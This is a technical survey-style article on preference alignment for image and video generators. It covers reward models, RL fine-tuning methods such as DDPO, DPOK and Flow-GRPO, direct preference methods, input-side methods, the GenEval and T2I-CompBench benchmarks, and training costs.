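# Preference tuning, reinforcement learning and input-side methods for aligning image and video generators

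## Where human preferences can act on an image or video generator

Text-to-image generators are neural networks that turn a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Closely related models produce video and sound. Developers train them on large collections of captioned material, so they learn to imitate that material, which only roughly matches what users want. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) lists the usual failures in images: wrong numbers of objects, colours on the wrong object, distorted limbs, styles most people dislike, and harmful content. Preference alignment means correcting such failures with evidence about which outputs people prefer.

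Developers can use human preferences to align an image or video generator in broadly three ways. They can train the generator further against a model that scores its outputs, train it further on pairs of better and worse outputs, or leave it unchanged and change its inputs. Changing the inputs is usually the lightest option because it doesn't require retraining a large network, so it matters how often it works as well as the other two.

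### One prompt and the image it produces

A user might enter the prompt "a green bench and a red car". In a typical system, a separate network, the text encoder, first converts the words into a list of vectors called the prompt embedding. The computer then fills an array with random numbers, the starting noise. The generator updates this array over several steps, using the embedding at each one, until the array holds an image. That image might show a green bench and a green car.

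In symbols, with $y$ for the prompt, $\tau$ for the text encoder, $z$ for the starting noise and $\theta$ for the generator's weights, the image is

$$x = G_\theta(\tau(y), z).$$

If sampling adds no further randomness, the same ingredients always give the same image, so anyone who wants the car red has to change one of them.

Changing the weights $\theta$ requires more training and affects every prompt from then on. Changing the prompt $y$ could mean rewriting it as "a green bench, and next to it a bright red car", or having a language model write a longer one. Changing the embedding $\tau(y)$ means adjusting the vectors directly, possibly to values that no English sentence would produce. Changing the starting noise $z$ may produce a red car with the same prompt and weights.

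Changes to the starting noise and the prompt are easy to combine. In *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) generated images from several starting noises and several prompt templates, one of which added "breathtaking" and "award-winning" to the user's words, then kept the image that their scoring model rated highest. Human raters preferred this image to the generator's ordinary output 71.4% of the time. *ReNO* (2024) uses a reward to optimise the noise itself, rather than to select from several random draws.

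### How the generators work

A diffusion model learns by repairing damage. During training, the developers take a real image $x_0$ and mix it with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon.$$

$\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ grows, so a small $t$ gives a slightly grainy picture and a large $t$ gives static. The network receives $x_t$, $t$ and the prompt embedding, and learns to predict the noise. Generation starts from pure static and repeatedly subtracts part of the predicted noise. Some samplers add a little fresh noise after every step, while others are deterministic. Most current systems do all this on a compressed version of the image, called its latent, which a decoder expands into pixels at the end.

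Coarse structure appears in the image before detail. Xu and colleagues ran a 40-step generation and used the network to predict the finished image at each step. Up to about step 15, the predicted images all scored badly on their reward model. After step 30, the good and bad ones were generally distinguishable.

A flow model replaces noise prediction with a velocity. (The usual convention for time also flips, with noise at $t=0$ and the image at $t=1$.) In the common version, training draws a straight line from a noise array $x_0$ to a real image $x_1$, so that $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t x_1$, and the network learns the direction of travel, which along that line is $x_1 - x_0$. To generate, one starts at noise and takes small steps:

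$$x_{t+\Delta} = x_t + \Delta \, v_\theta(x_t, y, t).$$

With 20 equal steps, $\Delta$ is 0.05. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) shows that diffusion and flow models both learn a time-varying velocity field that carries a simple noise distribution to the data distribution. An alignment method built for one can therefore often be used with the other, though details such as the sampler's randomness may need adjusting. Video adds a time dimension to the array, but the procedure is the same.

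In autoregressive image models, a tokenizer maps each image to a sequence of discrete codes, and the network learns to predict the next code from the prompt and the codes before it, much as a language model predicts the next word. To generate an image, the model samples one code at a time, and a decoder turns the finished sequence into pixels. Emu3, LlamaGen and SimpleAR work this way, and *Synthetic Curriculum Reinforces Compositional Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) uses them as baselines.

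These generators differ from diffusion models in two ways that matter for alignment. First, randomness enters at every draw, so there is no single array of starting noise to choose or correct in advance, though one can still generate many images and keep the best. Second, the probability of a whole image is the product of the probabilities of its codes, so reinforcement learning methods from language models apply with little change. Xu and colleagues point out that the multi-step denoising in latent diffusion models gives no such likelihood for the finished image, and researchers had to find ways around that.

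### From pairwise choices to a reward model

People are bad at giving images consistent marks out of ten. They find it easier to say which of two images they prefer, so most preference data consists of pairs. The standard way of turning pairs into scores is the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that each image $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$ for the prompt $y$, and that the probability of a person preferring $x_w$ to $x_l$ is

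$$P(x_w \succ x_l \mid y) = \frac{e^{r(x_w,y)}}{e^{r(x_w,y)} + e^{r(x_l,y)}} = \sigma\big(r(x_w,y) - r(x_l,y)\big),$$

where $\sigma(a) = 1/(1+e^{-a})$. Say the image with the red car scores 1.2 and the one with the green car 0.2. The difference is 1, and $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$, so the model expects about 73 people in 100 to choose the red car. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same answer. Only differences count, and a bare reward score has no meaning outside the model that produced it.

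A reward model is a network trained to compute $r$. Training minimises $-\log \sigma(r(x_w,y) - r(x_l,y))$ over the human choices. In the example, the loss is about 0.31 if the person chose the red car and about 1.31 if they chose the other, and the gradient pushes the chosen output's score up and the other's down.

Three families of reward model recur throughout research on image alignment: ImageReward, PickScore and HPS (the Human Preference Score). They build on existing networks that relate pictures to text, such as CLIP, which maps an image and a caption to vectors whose inner product measures how well the image and caption match. The first version of HPS learned from about 25,000 choices by users of the chat service Discord. *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) and *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describe the two later versions.

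| Reward model | Human comparisons | Who chose | Images | Base network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 136,892, on 8,878 prompts | Recruited and trained annotators, ranking 4 to 9 images per prompt | User-generated images from the DiffusionDB collection | BLIP |
| PickScore | 583,747, on 37,523 prompts | 4,375 users of a web app, judging images for their own prompts | Stable Diffusion 2.1, Stable Diffusion XL variants, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 | CLIP |
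| HPS v2 | 798,090, of which 645,090 for training | 57 contractors | Nine generators, plus real photographs | CLIP |
| HPS v3 | 1.17 million | 9 to 19 annotators for most pairs, plus choices by Midjourney users | 16 generators, plus real photographs | Qwen2-VL |

PickScore was trained on the choices of people who had an image in mind, and its training counts a tie as half a vote for each side. HPS v2 used ChatGPT to remove style words from DiffusionDB prompts, because about 15% of them contain the name of one fantasy illustrator, Greg Rutkowski, and many ask for contradictory styles. HPS v3 predicts a spread around each score to allow for annotators who disagree or make mistakes.

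On the Pick-a-Pic test set, PickScore predicted human choices with 70.5% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for the first HPS and 61.1% for ImageReward. Human annotators reached 68.0%, and chance was 56.8% because of how the measure credits ties. On the HPS v2 test set, HPS v2 reached 83.3%, PickScore 79.8% and ImageReward 74.0%, while two humans agreed with each other 78.1% of the time. PickScore and HPS v2 each did best on data from their own collection. That is what one would expect if "human preference" varied with the people asked and the images shown, and it is a reason to distrust results that rely on a single reward model for evaluation.

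Claims of superhuman accuracy also need care. Kirstain et al. say that their human annotators, who were friends and colleagues, did not know what the original user wanted. A reward model's accuracy also depends on the prompt. *DPOK* (2023) measured ImageReward's accuracy against human labels at 86% on prompts about colour, 74% on counting, and 65% on complex prompts from real users. Such errors mostly average out when a reward model ranks generators by their average score. They can do more harm when a generator is trained against the score, because training can exploit the reward model's mistakes (reward hacking). For example, *Guidance Matters* (2026) reports that HPS v2 gives higher scores to more saturated images.

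### The shared objective

Someone with a reward model could tell the generator to maximise the score and nothing else. The obvious risk is that it ends up producing one strange, high-scoring kind of image. Most methods therefore pursue a compromise, which Ouyang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Diffusion Model and Flow Matching for Text-to-Image Generation*, write as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi(\cdot\mid y)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid y)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid y)\big),$$

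averaged over prompts. Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the distribution of images from the original generator and $\pi$ the distribution from the tuned one. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the two are identical and grows as they separate, and $\beta$ sets the price of separation.

The method came from language models. *Integrating Reinforcement Learning with Visual Generative Models* (Liang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) cites InstructGPT, whose developers trained a reward model on human rankings of the language model's answers, then used reinforcement learning to train the language model to earn higher rewards.

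The objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(x \mid y) = \frac{1}{Z(y)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x \mid y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $Z(y)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, substitute $r = \beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta \log Z$ into the objective. It becomes $\beta \log Z(y) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \| \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is at its best, zero, exactly when $\pi = \pi^*$.

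The formula multiplies each image's probability under the original generator by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the image's reward and $\beta$ is the penalty strength, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose the original generator paints the car red in 20% of its images, a red car earns reward 1, and any other colour earns 0. With $\beta = 0.5$, red-car images gain a weight of $e^2 \approx 7.4$, and their share rises to $0.2 \times 7.4 / (0.2 \times 7.4 + 0.8) \approx 65\%$. The share is only 29% with $\beta = 2$, and over 99.9% with $\beta = 0.1$.

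The formula gives zero probability to any image that the original generator would never produce, however high its reward. Images with equal reward keep their relative frequencies, so in the ideal case only the images that score badly are lost. When $\beta$ is small, small errors in the reward cause large errors in how often images appear. At $\beta = 0.1$, an image that the reward model overrates by 0.3 becomes about 20 times too common.

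The formula describes a target distribution, which can be approached with or without changing the generator's weights. One way is further training. Another is to draw many images from the untouched generator and resample them in proportion to $\exp(r/\beta)$, which approaches the same distribution as the number of draws grows. The main practical difference is that training takes a lot of compute once, while resampling takes extra compute for every image.

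Real methods only approximate $\pi^*$, and some optimise a different objective. DDPO, an early reinforcement learning method for diffusion models, maximises expected reward without a KL term (Wu, Si and colleagues' 2025 survey, *Preference Alignment on Diffusion Model*), whereas DPOK keeps the term.

### Three families, and the cases between them

Alignment in the style of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes the generator's weights to raise the scores that a separate reward function gives its outputs. It usually uses reinforcement learning, such as GRPO, which scores each output against others made for the same prompt.

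Direct preference methods also change the weights, but they use a loss computed on preferred and rejected outputs, without a reinforcement learning loop. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO), whose loss comes from rearranging the formula for $\pi^*$ to eliminate the reward.

An input-side method leaves the generator's weights fixed and changes the prompt, its embedding or the starting noise.

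Several methods fall between these categories. The most common is reward backpropagation, which differentiates a reward model's score with respect to the image and passes the gradient back into the generator. This is possible because the reward model is a neural network. ReFL, from Xu and colleagues, runs the generator to a randomly chosen late step (between 30 and 40 of 40), predicts the finished image from there, scores it with ImageReward and adjusts the weights to raise the score. Reward backpropagation belongs with the RLHF-style methods because it also changes the weights to raise a separate score and is equally exposed to that score's mistakes. The survey by Wu and colleagues also groups DRaFT and AlignProp, two other backpropagation methods, with them. Strictly speaking, reward backpropagation isn't reinforcement learning, since the gradient comes from the reward model itself.

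Ordinary DPO trains offline, on a fixed set of pairs. In online DPO, the current generator produces new pairs during training, and a person or a reward model picks the winner of each. This resembles reinforcement learning, but online DPO still counts as a direct preference method because its update uses a loss on a preferred and a rejected output. If a reward model picks the winners, its errors affect training, as they do in reinforcement learning. A comparison between online reinforcement learning and offline DPO changes both the loss and the source of the data.

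Human preferences can also act on the text encoder, which TextCraftor fine-tunes using reward functions. This approach falls between changing the input and changing the weights. It changes the embedding that the main image network receives, but it does so by training weights, and the change applies to every future prompt. Prompt Auto-Editing is more clearly an input-side method. Although it uses reinforcement learning, it trains a separate model to edit prompts and leaves the generator fixed.

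Guidance doesn't fit neatly into any of the three definitions, because it adds a correction at each sampling step without changing the generator's weights or inputs. Ouyang and colleagues prove that for diffusion models the right correction is the gradient of $\log \mathbb{E}[\exp(r/\beta)]$, where the expectation is over the finished images that the current noisy image could still become. They train a small network to estimate it. In practice, guidance is more like an input-side method than a fine-tuning one, since it can be switched off.

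### GenEval and T2I-CompBench

Reward models give an image one score for everything people might like about it. Researchers mostly use two benchmarks to check whether the image matches specific details in the prompt, such as the color of a car.

The GenEval benchmark (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) has 553 short prompts in six tasks: a single object (80 prompts), two objects (99), counting two to four objects (80), the colour of one object (94), relative position (100), and attribute binding, which asks for two objects in two different colours (100). The prompts combine templates with 80 everyday object names and 11 basic colours. The prompt "a photo of a green bench and a red car" would fall under attribute binding.

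An object detector, Mask2Former, first looks for a bench and a car. For counting prompts, the evaluator compares the number of detections with the number requested, and for position prompts it compares the centres of the bounding boxes. For colour, it crops each object, paints the background grey and uses CLIP to pick among the candidate colours. An image passes only if it meets every requirement in the prompt, so the one with the green car scores 0 even if the bench is correct. The overall score is the average of the pass rates on the six tasks.

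Ghosh and colleagues collected 6,000 annotations on 1,200 images to check GenEval. Its judgments matched the annotators' 83% of the time, and the annotators agreed with one another 88% of the time. GenEval had trouble with overlapping objects of the same type, objects with holes in them, and clip art.

In 2023 the best open model tested on GenEval, IF-XL, scored 0.61, and no model passed more than 15% of the images testing object position. Most of the room for improvement has since gone. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) lists 0.89 for OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and 0.87 for the open-weight Qwen-Image, but warns of a substantial gap between GenEval and human preference. *RAISE* (2026) reports 0.94 for a method that needs no training and refines its outputs through repeated checks.

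At that level the evaluator's own mistakes start to dominate. In an audit reported by *EPIC* (2026), GPT-5.5 re-examined 227 images that GenEval had failed and judged that 190 (84%) satisfied the prompt. The audit covered only failures, so it doesn't measure how many bad images GenEval passes, and GPT-5.5 may be wrong as well. Even so, a difference of two or three points between systems near 0.9 is weak evidence that one is better. *EPIC* uses a newer version, GenEval2, for its main results. The original test is probably still informative for older generators with mid-range scores.

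T2I-CompBench is broader and gives partial credit. The first version had 6,000 prompts in six categories. *T2I-CompBench++* (Huang, Duan and colleagues, 2023) extended it to 8,000 prompts in eight categories: colour, shape, texture, two-dimensional position, three-dimensional position, non-spatial relations such as "watching" or "wearing", numbers of objects from one to eight, and complex scenes. Each category has 700 prompts for training and 300 for testing.

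No single scorer handles all of these, so the benchmark uses several:

- For colour, shape and texture, the image model BLIP answers one question per object, here "a green bench?" and "a red car?", and the score is the product of its probabilities of "yes". If those were 0.95 and 0.10, the image would score 0.095.
- For position, a detector called UniDet compares bounding boxes, with estimated depth for "in front of" and "behind".
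- For numbers, half the credit goes to the presence of each kind of object and half to the right count. An image with one pear and two knives, for a prompt that wanted three knives, scores 0.75.
- For non-spatial relations it uses the match between CLIP's image and text vectors, and for complex scenes an average of the three scorers above.

The complex prompts are the weakest part. *A Contrastive Compositional Benchmark for Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2023) reports that 22 of 100 complex prompts sampled at random from the original version were subjective or contradictory. One was "The jagged zigzag was nestled between the smooth curve and the curved line," for which no generator can produce an image that two people would agree is correct.

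Automatic scoring creates another problem when the same metrics are used to train and evaluate a generator. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2 on those of its images that scored well, weighting each image by its score. Because the scores came from the benchmark's own metrics, a higher benchmark score might show only that the generator had become better at producing images that BLIP and UniDet score highly. To address this, they also trained a version on images selected with different models.

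## Reinforcement learning against a reward model

The most direct way to train a generator against a reward model is to raise the probability of images that score well. A diffusion model gives no usable probability for a finished image, so DDPO and DPOK, which two teams developed independently in 2023, use the probability of each denoising step instead.

### Denoising as a sequence of decisions

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each state, to collect as much reward as possible. *DPOK* describes image generation in these terms. The policy is the generator. The state is the prompt and the current noisy image, and the action is the slightly cleaner image that comes next. The reward is zero at every step except the last, when the reward model scores the result.

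This helps because the samplers in DDPO and DPOK are random. At each step the network computes a mean, and the sampler draws the next image from a Gaussian distribution around it, with a spread that training leaves alone. The density of a Gaussian is a simple formula, so a computer can evaluate and differentiate the probability of each step. The gradient of the expected reward is then

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}\big[r(x_0,y)\big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[r(x_0,y)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,y)\Big].$$

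The developers generate an image, score it, and adjust the weights so that each step that produced it becomes more likely, in proportion to the score. This update uses the score's value but not its derivative, so the score can come from an object detector, a spelling check or a person.

*A Simple and Effective Reinforcement Learning Method for Text-to-Image Diffusion Fine-tuning* (Gupta, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) describes two weaknesses of this plain version, REINFORCE. Its gradient estimates vary a lot from batch to batch, and each image supports only one update, because after the update the image no longer comes from the current generator. DDPO instead uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), which reweights images from a slightly older generator so that training can reuse them, and removes the incentive to change the generator much in one go. This set-up is more demanding. Gupta and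 colleagues count three models in memory at once (a reference copy of the generator, the generator in training and the reward model) and warn that PPO is very sensitive to its settings.

DPOK also has a KL penalty. Here the original problem returns, since the penalty should compare distributions of finished images, and nobody can compute those. *DPOK* proves that the divergence between finished images is never larger than the sum of the divergences at the individual steps:

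$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(x_0|y)\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_0|y)\big) \le \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{x_t\sim p_\theta}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(x_{t-1}|x_t,y)\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_{t-1}|x_t,y)\big)\Big].$$

Each term on the right compares two Gaussians and is easy to compute, so the method penalises the sum of these terms. For speed, it also drops one term of the exact gradient. Each round of training starts with fresh images from the current generator, so the reward model and the penalty both act on what it now produces. With Stable Diffusion and ImageReward, this generally gave images that matched the prompt better and were of higher quality than those from supervised fine-tuning on reward-weighted images.

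### How Flow-GRPO trains a flow model

DDPO and DPOK rely on a random sampler, but flow models usually use a deterministic one. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adapted the approach to flow models by adding randomness to the sampler and then applying GRPO, which compares images made for the same prompt.

A deterministic sampler can produce only one next image from any given noisy image. This is a problem for PPO and GRPO, which measure how much more likely the latest update made a particular step. The old network gave that step all the probability, and the new network, whose velocity is slightly different, gives it none, so the comparison isn't useful. It is still possible to compute a density for the images by tracking how the flow stretches and squeezes the space of images, but this takes a lot of computation. The generator also has to produce varied images to discover which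 ones earn reward, and a deterministic sampler varies only the starting noise.

**From ODE to SDE.** The deterministic sampler follows an ordinary differential equation (ODE), which gives a velocity at every point. Liu and colleagues replace it with a stochastic differential equation (SDE), which adds random kicks. In their convention time runs from $t=1$ for pure noise down to $t=0$ for the image, the reverse of the earlier description of flow models. With a step of length $h$, the update is

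$$x_{t-h} = x_t - h\,v_\theta - h\,\frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\,\hat{x}_1 + \sigma_t\sqrt{h}\,\epsilon, \qquad \hat{x}_1 = x_t + (1-t)\,v_\theta.$$

The first two terms are the ordinary flow step. The quantity $\hat{x}_1$ is the network's current estimate of the noise in the image. The third term removes a little more of this noise than the ordinary step does, and the fourth adds fresh noise $\epsilon$ to replace it. For small steps the two balance, so at every $t$ the noisy images have the same overall distribution as under the ordinary flow, and the network still receives the kind of input it was trained on.

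The amount of noise follows a schedule that stays fixed throughout training, $\sigma_t = a\sqrt{t/(1-t)}$. Liu and colleagues use $a = 0.7$. Halfway through sampling with ten equal steps, $\sigma_t$ is 0.7 and $h$ is 0.1, so the sampler removes an extra 4.9% of the estimated noise and adds fresh noise with a standard deviation of about 0.22. At $a = 0.1$, the images varied too little and the reward rose slowly. Far too much noise ruined the images, which received zero reward, and training failed.

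**Scoring a group.** The generator makes a group of images for one prompt, and the reward function scores each one. GRPO turns the scores into advantages by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Suppose a group of four images receives rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.224, so the advantages are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Training makes the last two images more likely and the first two less likely. The group mean replaces the second network that PPO commonly trains to predict the expected reward. If all four images receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal.

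LOOP, a method from Gupta and colleagues, uses a similar comparison but subtracts a baseline without dividing by the standard deviation. This matters when scores nearly tie, because GRPO, which does divide, would give rewards of 0.502, 0.504, 0.506 and 0.508 the same advantages as the group above.

**The clipped update.** Each step now has a Gaussian density, so the computer can calculate the ratio $\rho$ between its probability under the generator in training and its probability under the version that made the images. For each image and step, training maximises

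$$\min\big(\rho\,A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, for example, the first part grows with $\rho$ for the best image in the group until the step is 10% more likely than it was, then stays flat. For the worst image, it grows as $\rho$ falls until the step is 10% less likely, then stays flat. These limits keep one lucky or unlucky group from changing the generator too much. All the steps of an image share the same advantage, because the reward is given only at the end and doesn't show how much each step contributed.

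**The KL penalty.** As in DPOK, the penalty compares the tuned and original generators at each step. The two Gaussians have the same spread, so their divergence depends only on the distance between their means:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{\|\mu_\theta - \mu_{\mathrm{ref}}\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2 h}.$$

The penalty is proportional to the squared difference between the two velocities. Its strength $\beta$ is 0.04 for composition and text rendering and 0.01 for PickScore.

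Liu and colleagues also made training over four times faster, with no loss in the final reward, by generating training images in 10 steps while keeping the usual 40 for testing. The 10-step images have blurred details and drifting colours, but GRPO only needs their relative quality within a group. Going down to 5 steps gave no consistent further gain.

DanceGRPO, published in the same year, takes the same basic approach. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (McAllister, Aittala and colleagues, 2026) describes both methods as treating the steps of a flow sampler as separate random actions and normalising rewards within a group.

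### Results on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium

Liu and colleagues tested Flow-GRPO on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (SD3.5-M), a flow model, with three rewards. The composition reward uses GenEval's object detector and gives partial credit. The text reward falls with the number of letters that would have to change to match the requested words, so a sign that reads "OPAN" instead of "OPEN" earns 0.75. The third reward is PickScore. To look for side effects, they also ran each tuned generator on DrawBench, a varied set of prompts, and measured image quality with DeQA, a model that detects distortions and damaged textures. Before tuning, SD3.5-M had a DeQA score of 4.07.

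| Training reward | Score before | After, with KL | After, without KL | DeQA, with KL | DeQA, without KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composition (GenEval) | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 4.01 | 2.77 |
| Text rendering | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 4.06 | 3.66 |
| PickScore | 21.72 | 23.31 | 23.41 | 4.22 | 4.16 |

The largest gain within GenEval was in object position, where the score rose from 0.24 to 0.99. Flow-GRPO also outperformed online and offline versions of DPO in the same study.

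The GenEval result has the same weakness as fine-tuning on T2I-CompBench's own metrics, because the same detector supplied the training reward and the test score. Liu and colleagues removed test prompts from the training set, including versions with the objects in a different order, but that doesn't remove the problem. Their other tests suggest that much of the skill is real, even if 0.95 overstates it somewhat. A version trained on 60 kinds of object scored 0.90 on 20 kinds that were not in this training, up from 0.64. After training on counts of two to four, the generator's accuracy on five or six objects rose from 0.13 to 0.48. On T2I-CompBench++, which uses different scorers, the score for two-dimensional position rose from 0.285 to 0.545 and the score for numbers of objects from 0.593 to 0.675, while the texture score fell slightly. All of these measurements are automatic, however, and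 none directly tests whether people prefer the new images.

The KL penalty hardly changes the score in training, but without it the composition-trained generator's image quality falls sharply. This may explain an apparent disagreement in the literature. Gupta and colleagues leave the penalty out of LOOP, citing DDPO's finding that it makes no difference to final performance. The table is consistent with that if performance means the trained reward, but the damage appears in things the reward doesn't measure. With PickScore as the reward, quality held up without the penalty, but different starting noises led to nearly identical images. The penalty slows training, and Liu and colleagues still saw occasional reward hacking with it on.

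### Using the reward's gradient

Flow-GRPO uses only each image's score, while reward backpropagation uses the gradient of the score, which shows how each pixel should change to raise it. The main difficulty is that many steps separate the image from the generator's weights. A gradient through 40 denoising steps requires the intermediate results of 40 runs of a large network, and small errors can grow along the way. *DPOK* cites memory use and numerical instability as its reasons for choosing a policy gradient. Backpropagation methods therefore limit the number of steps or reduce the memory they need. ReFL trains at one randomly chosen step, while DRaFT backpropagates through the last few. AlignProp also backpropagates through the denoising chain, and saves memory by recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them.

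Backpropagation also needs a differentiable reward, such as PickScore or ImageReward. A count of detected benches or misspelled letters changes in whole-number steps, so it gives no gradient. Flow-GRPO's biggest gains came from two rewards of this kind.

### Training on re-noised images

DiffusionNFT (2025) trains the generator on finished images and their scores. It mixes each image with fresh noise, as in the generator's original training, and has the network predict the velocity. The loss pulls the network towards predictions that suit high-scoring images and away from those that suit low-scoring ones. Training with this forward noising process doesn't require the probability of any sampling step, so the generator can keep its deterministic sampler, and developers need to store only the finished images, not the steps that produced them.

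DGPO (direct group preference optimization) also trains this way, and Hu, Mehra and Mussmann (2026), in *SPROUT*, set out its loss. Let $\mathcal{E}_\theta(x)$ be the tuned generator's squared error in predicting the noise added to image $x$, and $\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)$ the original generator's error on the same noisy image. For a group of $G$ images with the advantages defined above, DGPO computes

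$$S = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\,\big[\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_i) - \mathcal{E}_\theta(x_i)\big]$$

and minimises $\frac{1}{\beta}\log(1+e^{-\beta S})$. To make $S$ large, the generator has to get better at denoising the images with positive advantages and worse at denoising the rest. In the group of four, suppose its error falls by 0.01 on the best image, rises by 0.01 on the worst and stays the same on the other two. Then $S$ is about 0.0067.

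Hu and colleagues chose DGPO partly because its developers report improving GenEval scores with far less training than Flow-GRPO. But the approach may have its own difficulties, as McAllister and colleagues write that two related methods that also combine reinforcement learning with the ordinary denoising loss need strong regularisation to stay stable on images.

### Finite difference flow optimization

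Flow-GRPO learns inefficiently from the random noise it adds at each sampling step. Each addition changes the whole image, but the score reflects only their combined effect. If an image scores well, training pushes the generator towards every addition that produced it, including any that lowered the score or had no effect on it. McAllister and colleagues say that close to half of the individual updates may push against the reward. The updates improve the reward only on average over many images, and the rest of their effect moves the generator in random directions.

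The alternative treats the whole sampling run as one action. It generates two images, $x$ and $\hat{x}$, from the same starting noise, adding just enough randomness during sampling to make some details differ. It then computes the difference between the images, $\Delta x = \hat{x} - x$, and between their rewards, $\Delta R = R(\hat{x}) - R(x)$. The product $\Delta R\,\Delta x$ points from the worse image to the better one. Training shifts the velocity at all 40 steps of both runs in that direction, after rescaling $\Delta x$ so that pairs with large differences don't dominate.

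Two street scenes generated for the prompt "a green bench and a red car" might be nearly identical, but with a red car in one and a green car in the other. The difference between them is close to zero except around the car, so the update mostly concerns the car. Flow-GRPO's update for the better image would also reinforce any random changes its sampler had made to the sky.

The method assumes that a small change to a partly generated image shifts the finished image in roughly the same direction. McAllister and colleagues show that for small changes, the average update follows the gradient of a smoothed version of the reward, distorted by the way the flow transforms images. The distortion is harmless under conditions that diffusion models seem to meet approximately, though one can construct exceptions.

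They compared the method with the official Flow-GRPO code on SD3.5-M, using the same number of images per epoch and three rewards. The first reward was PickScore, the second was a vision-language model's answer to whether the image matches the caption, and the third combined the two. Both methods did well on PickScore alone, which was the easiest, and the new one reached a slightly higher score much sooner. The gap was wider on the other two rewards. On the combined reward, the new method reached a chosen score 19 times faster in elapsed time when both used 40 steps, and 5 times faster when both used 10.

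Those speed-ups partly reflect slow Flow-GRPO code. According to their timings, overheads made each Flow-GRPO epoch take over 75% longer than it should have. After correcting for this with the same timings, the advantage is roughly 11-fold at 40 steps and 3-fold at 10, the number of steps Liu and colleagues recommend.

An ablation, in which McAllister and colleagues changed one component at a time, is more informative about where the advantage comes from. It measures how well images match their prompts using a separate benchmark, OneIG-Bench:

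| Version | After 200 epochs | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Flow-GRPO | 71.06 | 79.56 |
| Flow-GRPO with their random sampler | 76.74 | 82.94 |
| The same, with the finite difference update | 82.14 | 83.07 |
| Full method | 82.13 | 84.25 |

Most of the improvement in the best score comes from the replacement sampler. Flow-GRPO's sampler adds and removes slightly different amounts of noise when its steps are large. In the halfway example above, the image ends the step with a noise level of about 0.415 instead of the expected 0.4. The replacement sampler corrects this, and Flow-GRPO could adopt it too. The finite difference update mainly makes training faster.

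McAllister and colleagues also tested two variants that use the reward model's true gradient. Replacing $\Delta R\,\Delta x$ with that gradient at the finished image gave a best score of 83.73, no improvement on the full method. Carrying the gradient back through the sampling steps gave a best score of only 68.78. These results come from one implementation of backpropagation, not from DRaFT or AlignProp as published, but they suggest that an exact gradient is less useful than one might expect.

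They also report that Flow-GRPO's images changed style during training in ways unrelated to the reward. At epochs 670 and 1000, most prompts produced simple cartoons. After about 500 epochs, grid-like patterns appeared intermittently. Strong horizontal stripes covered the images at epoch 830 but were gone by epoch 835. McAllister and colleagues attribute the style drift to the random part of the updates. They never saw the grids with their own method, although it oversaturated colours and lost variety when they trained it well past 200 epochs.

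The comparison omits the KL penalty from both methods to expose the differences between them. This is an important limit because Liu and colleagues had already found that Flow-GRPO damages images without the penalty. The drift is good evidence that the updates are noisy, but weaker evidence of how Flow-GRPO performs with its recommended settings.

The new method needs only a choice between two images, so a person can replace the reward model. In a demonstration, one of the researchers judged 3,200 pairs in about four hours while the generator trained on the answers. The published examples improve visibly over 50 epochs, but there was only one judge and no measured score.

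### What the training costs

Reinforcement learning trains on images that the model generates during training, and it needs many of them. Flow-GRPO generates 24 images for each prompt in a batch, and Liu and colleagues trained on 24 NVIDIA A800 GPUs. McAllister and colleagues generate 864 images per epoch and use them for four weight updates. On an H200 GPU, an epoch took about 27 minutes with their method at 40 sampling steps and 46 minutes with the official Flow-GRPO code. At those rates, 200 epochs of their method require about 173,000 images and 90 GPU-hours, while 1,000 epochs of Flow-GRPO require 864,000 images and about 760 GPU-hours. Using ten sampling steps reduces the 90 GPU-hours to about 27. Both methods train only a small set of added weights (a low-rank adapter, or LoRA), so updating the full generator would need more memory.

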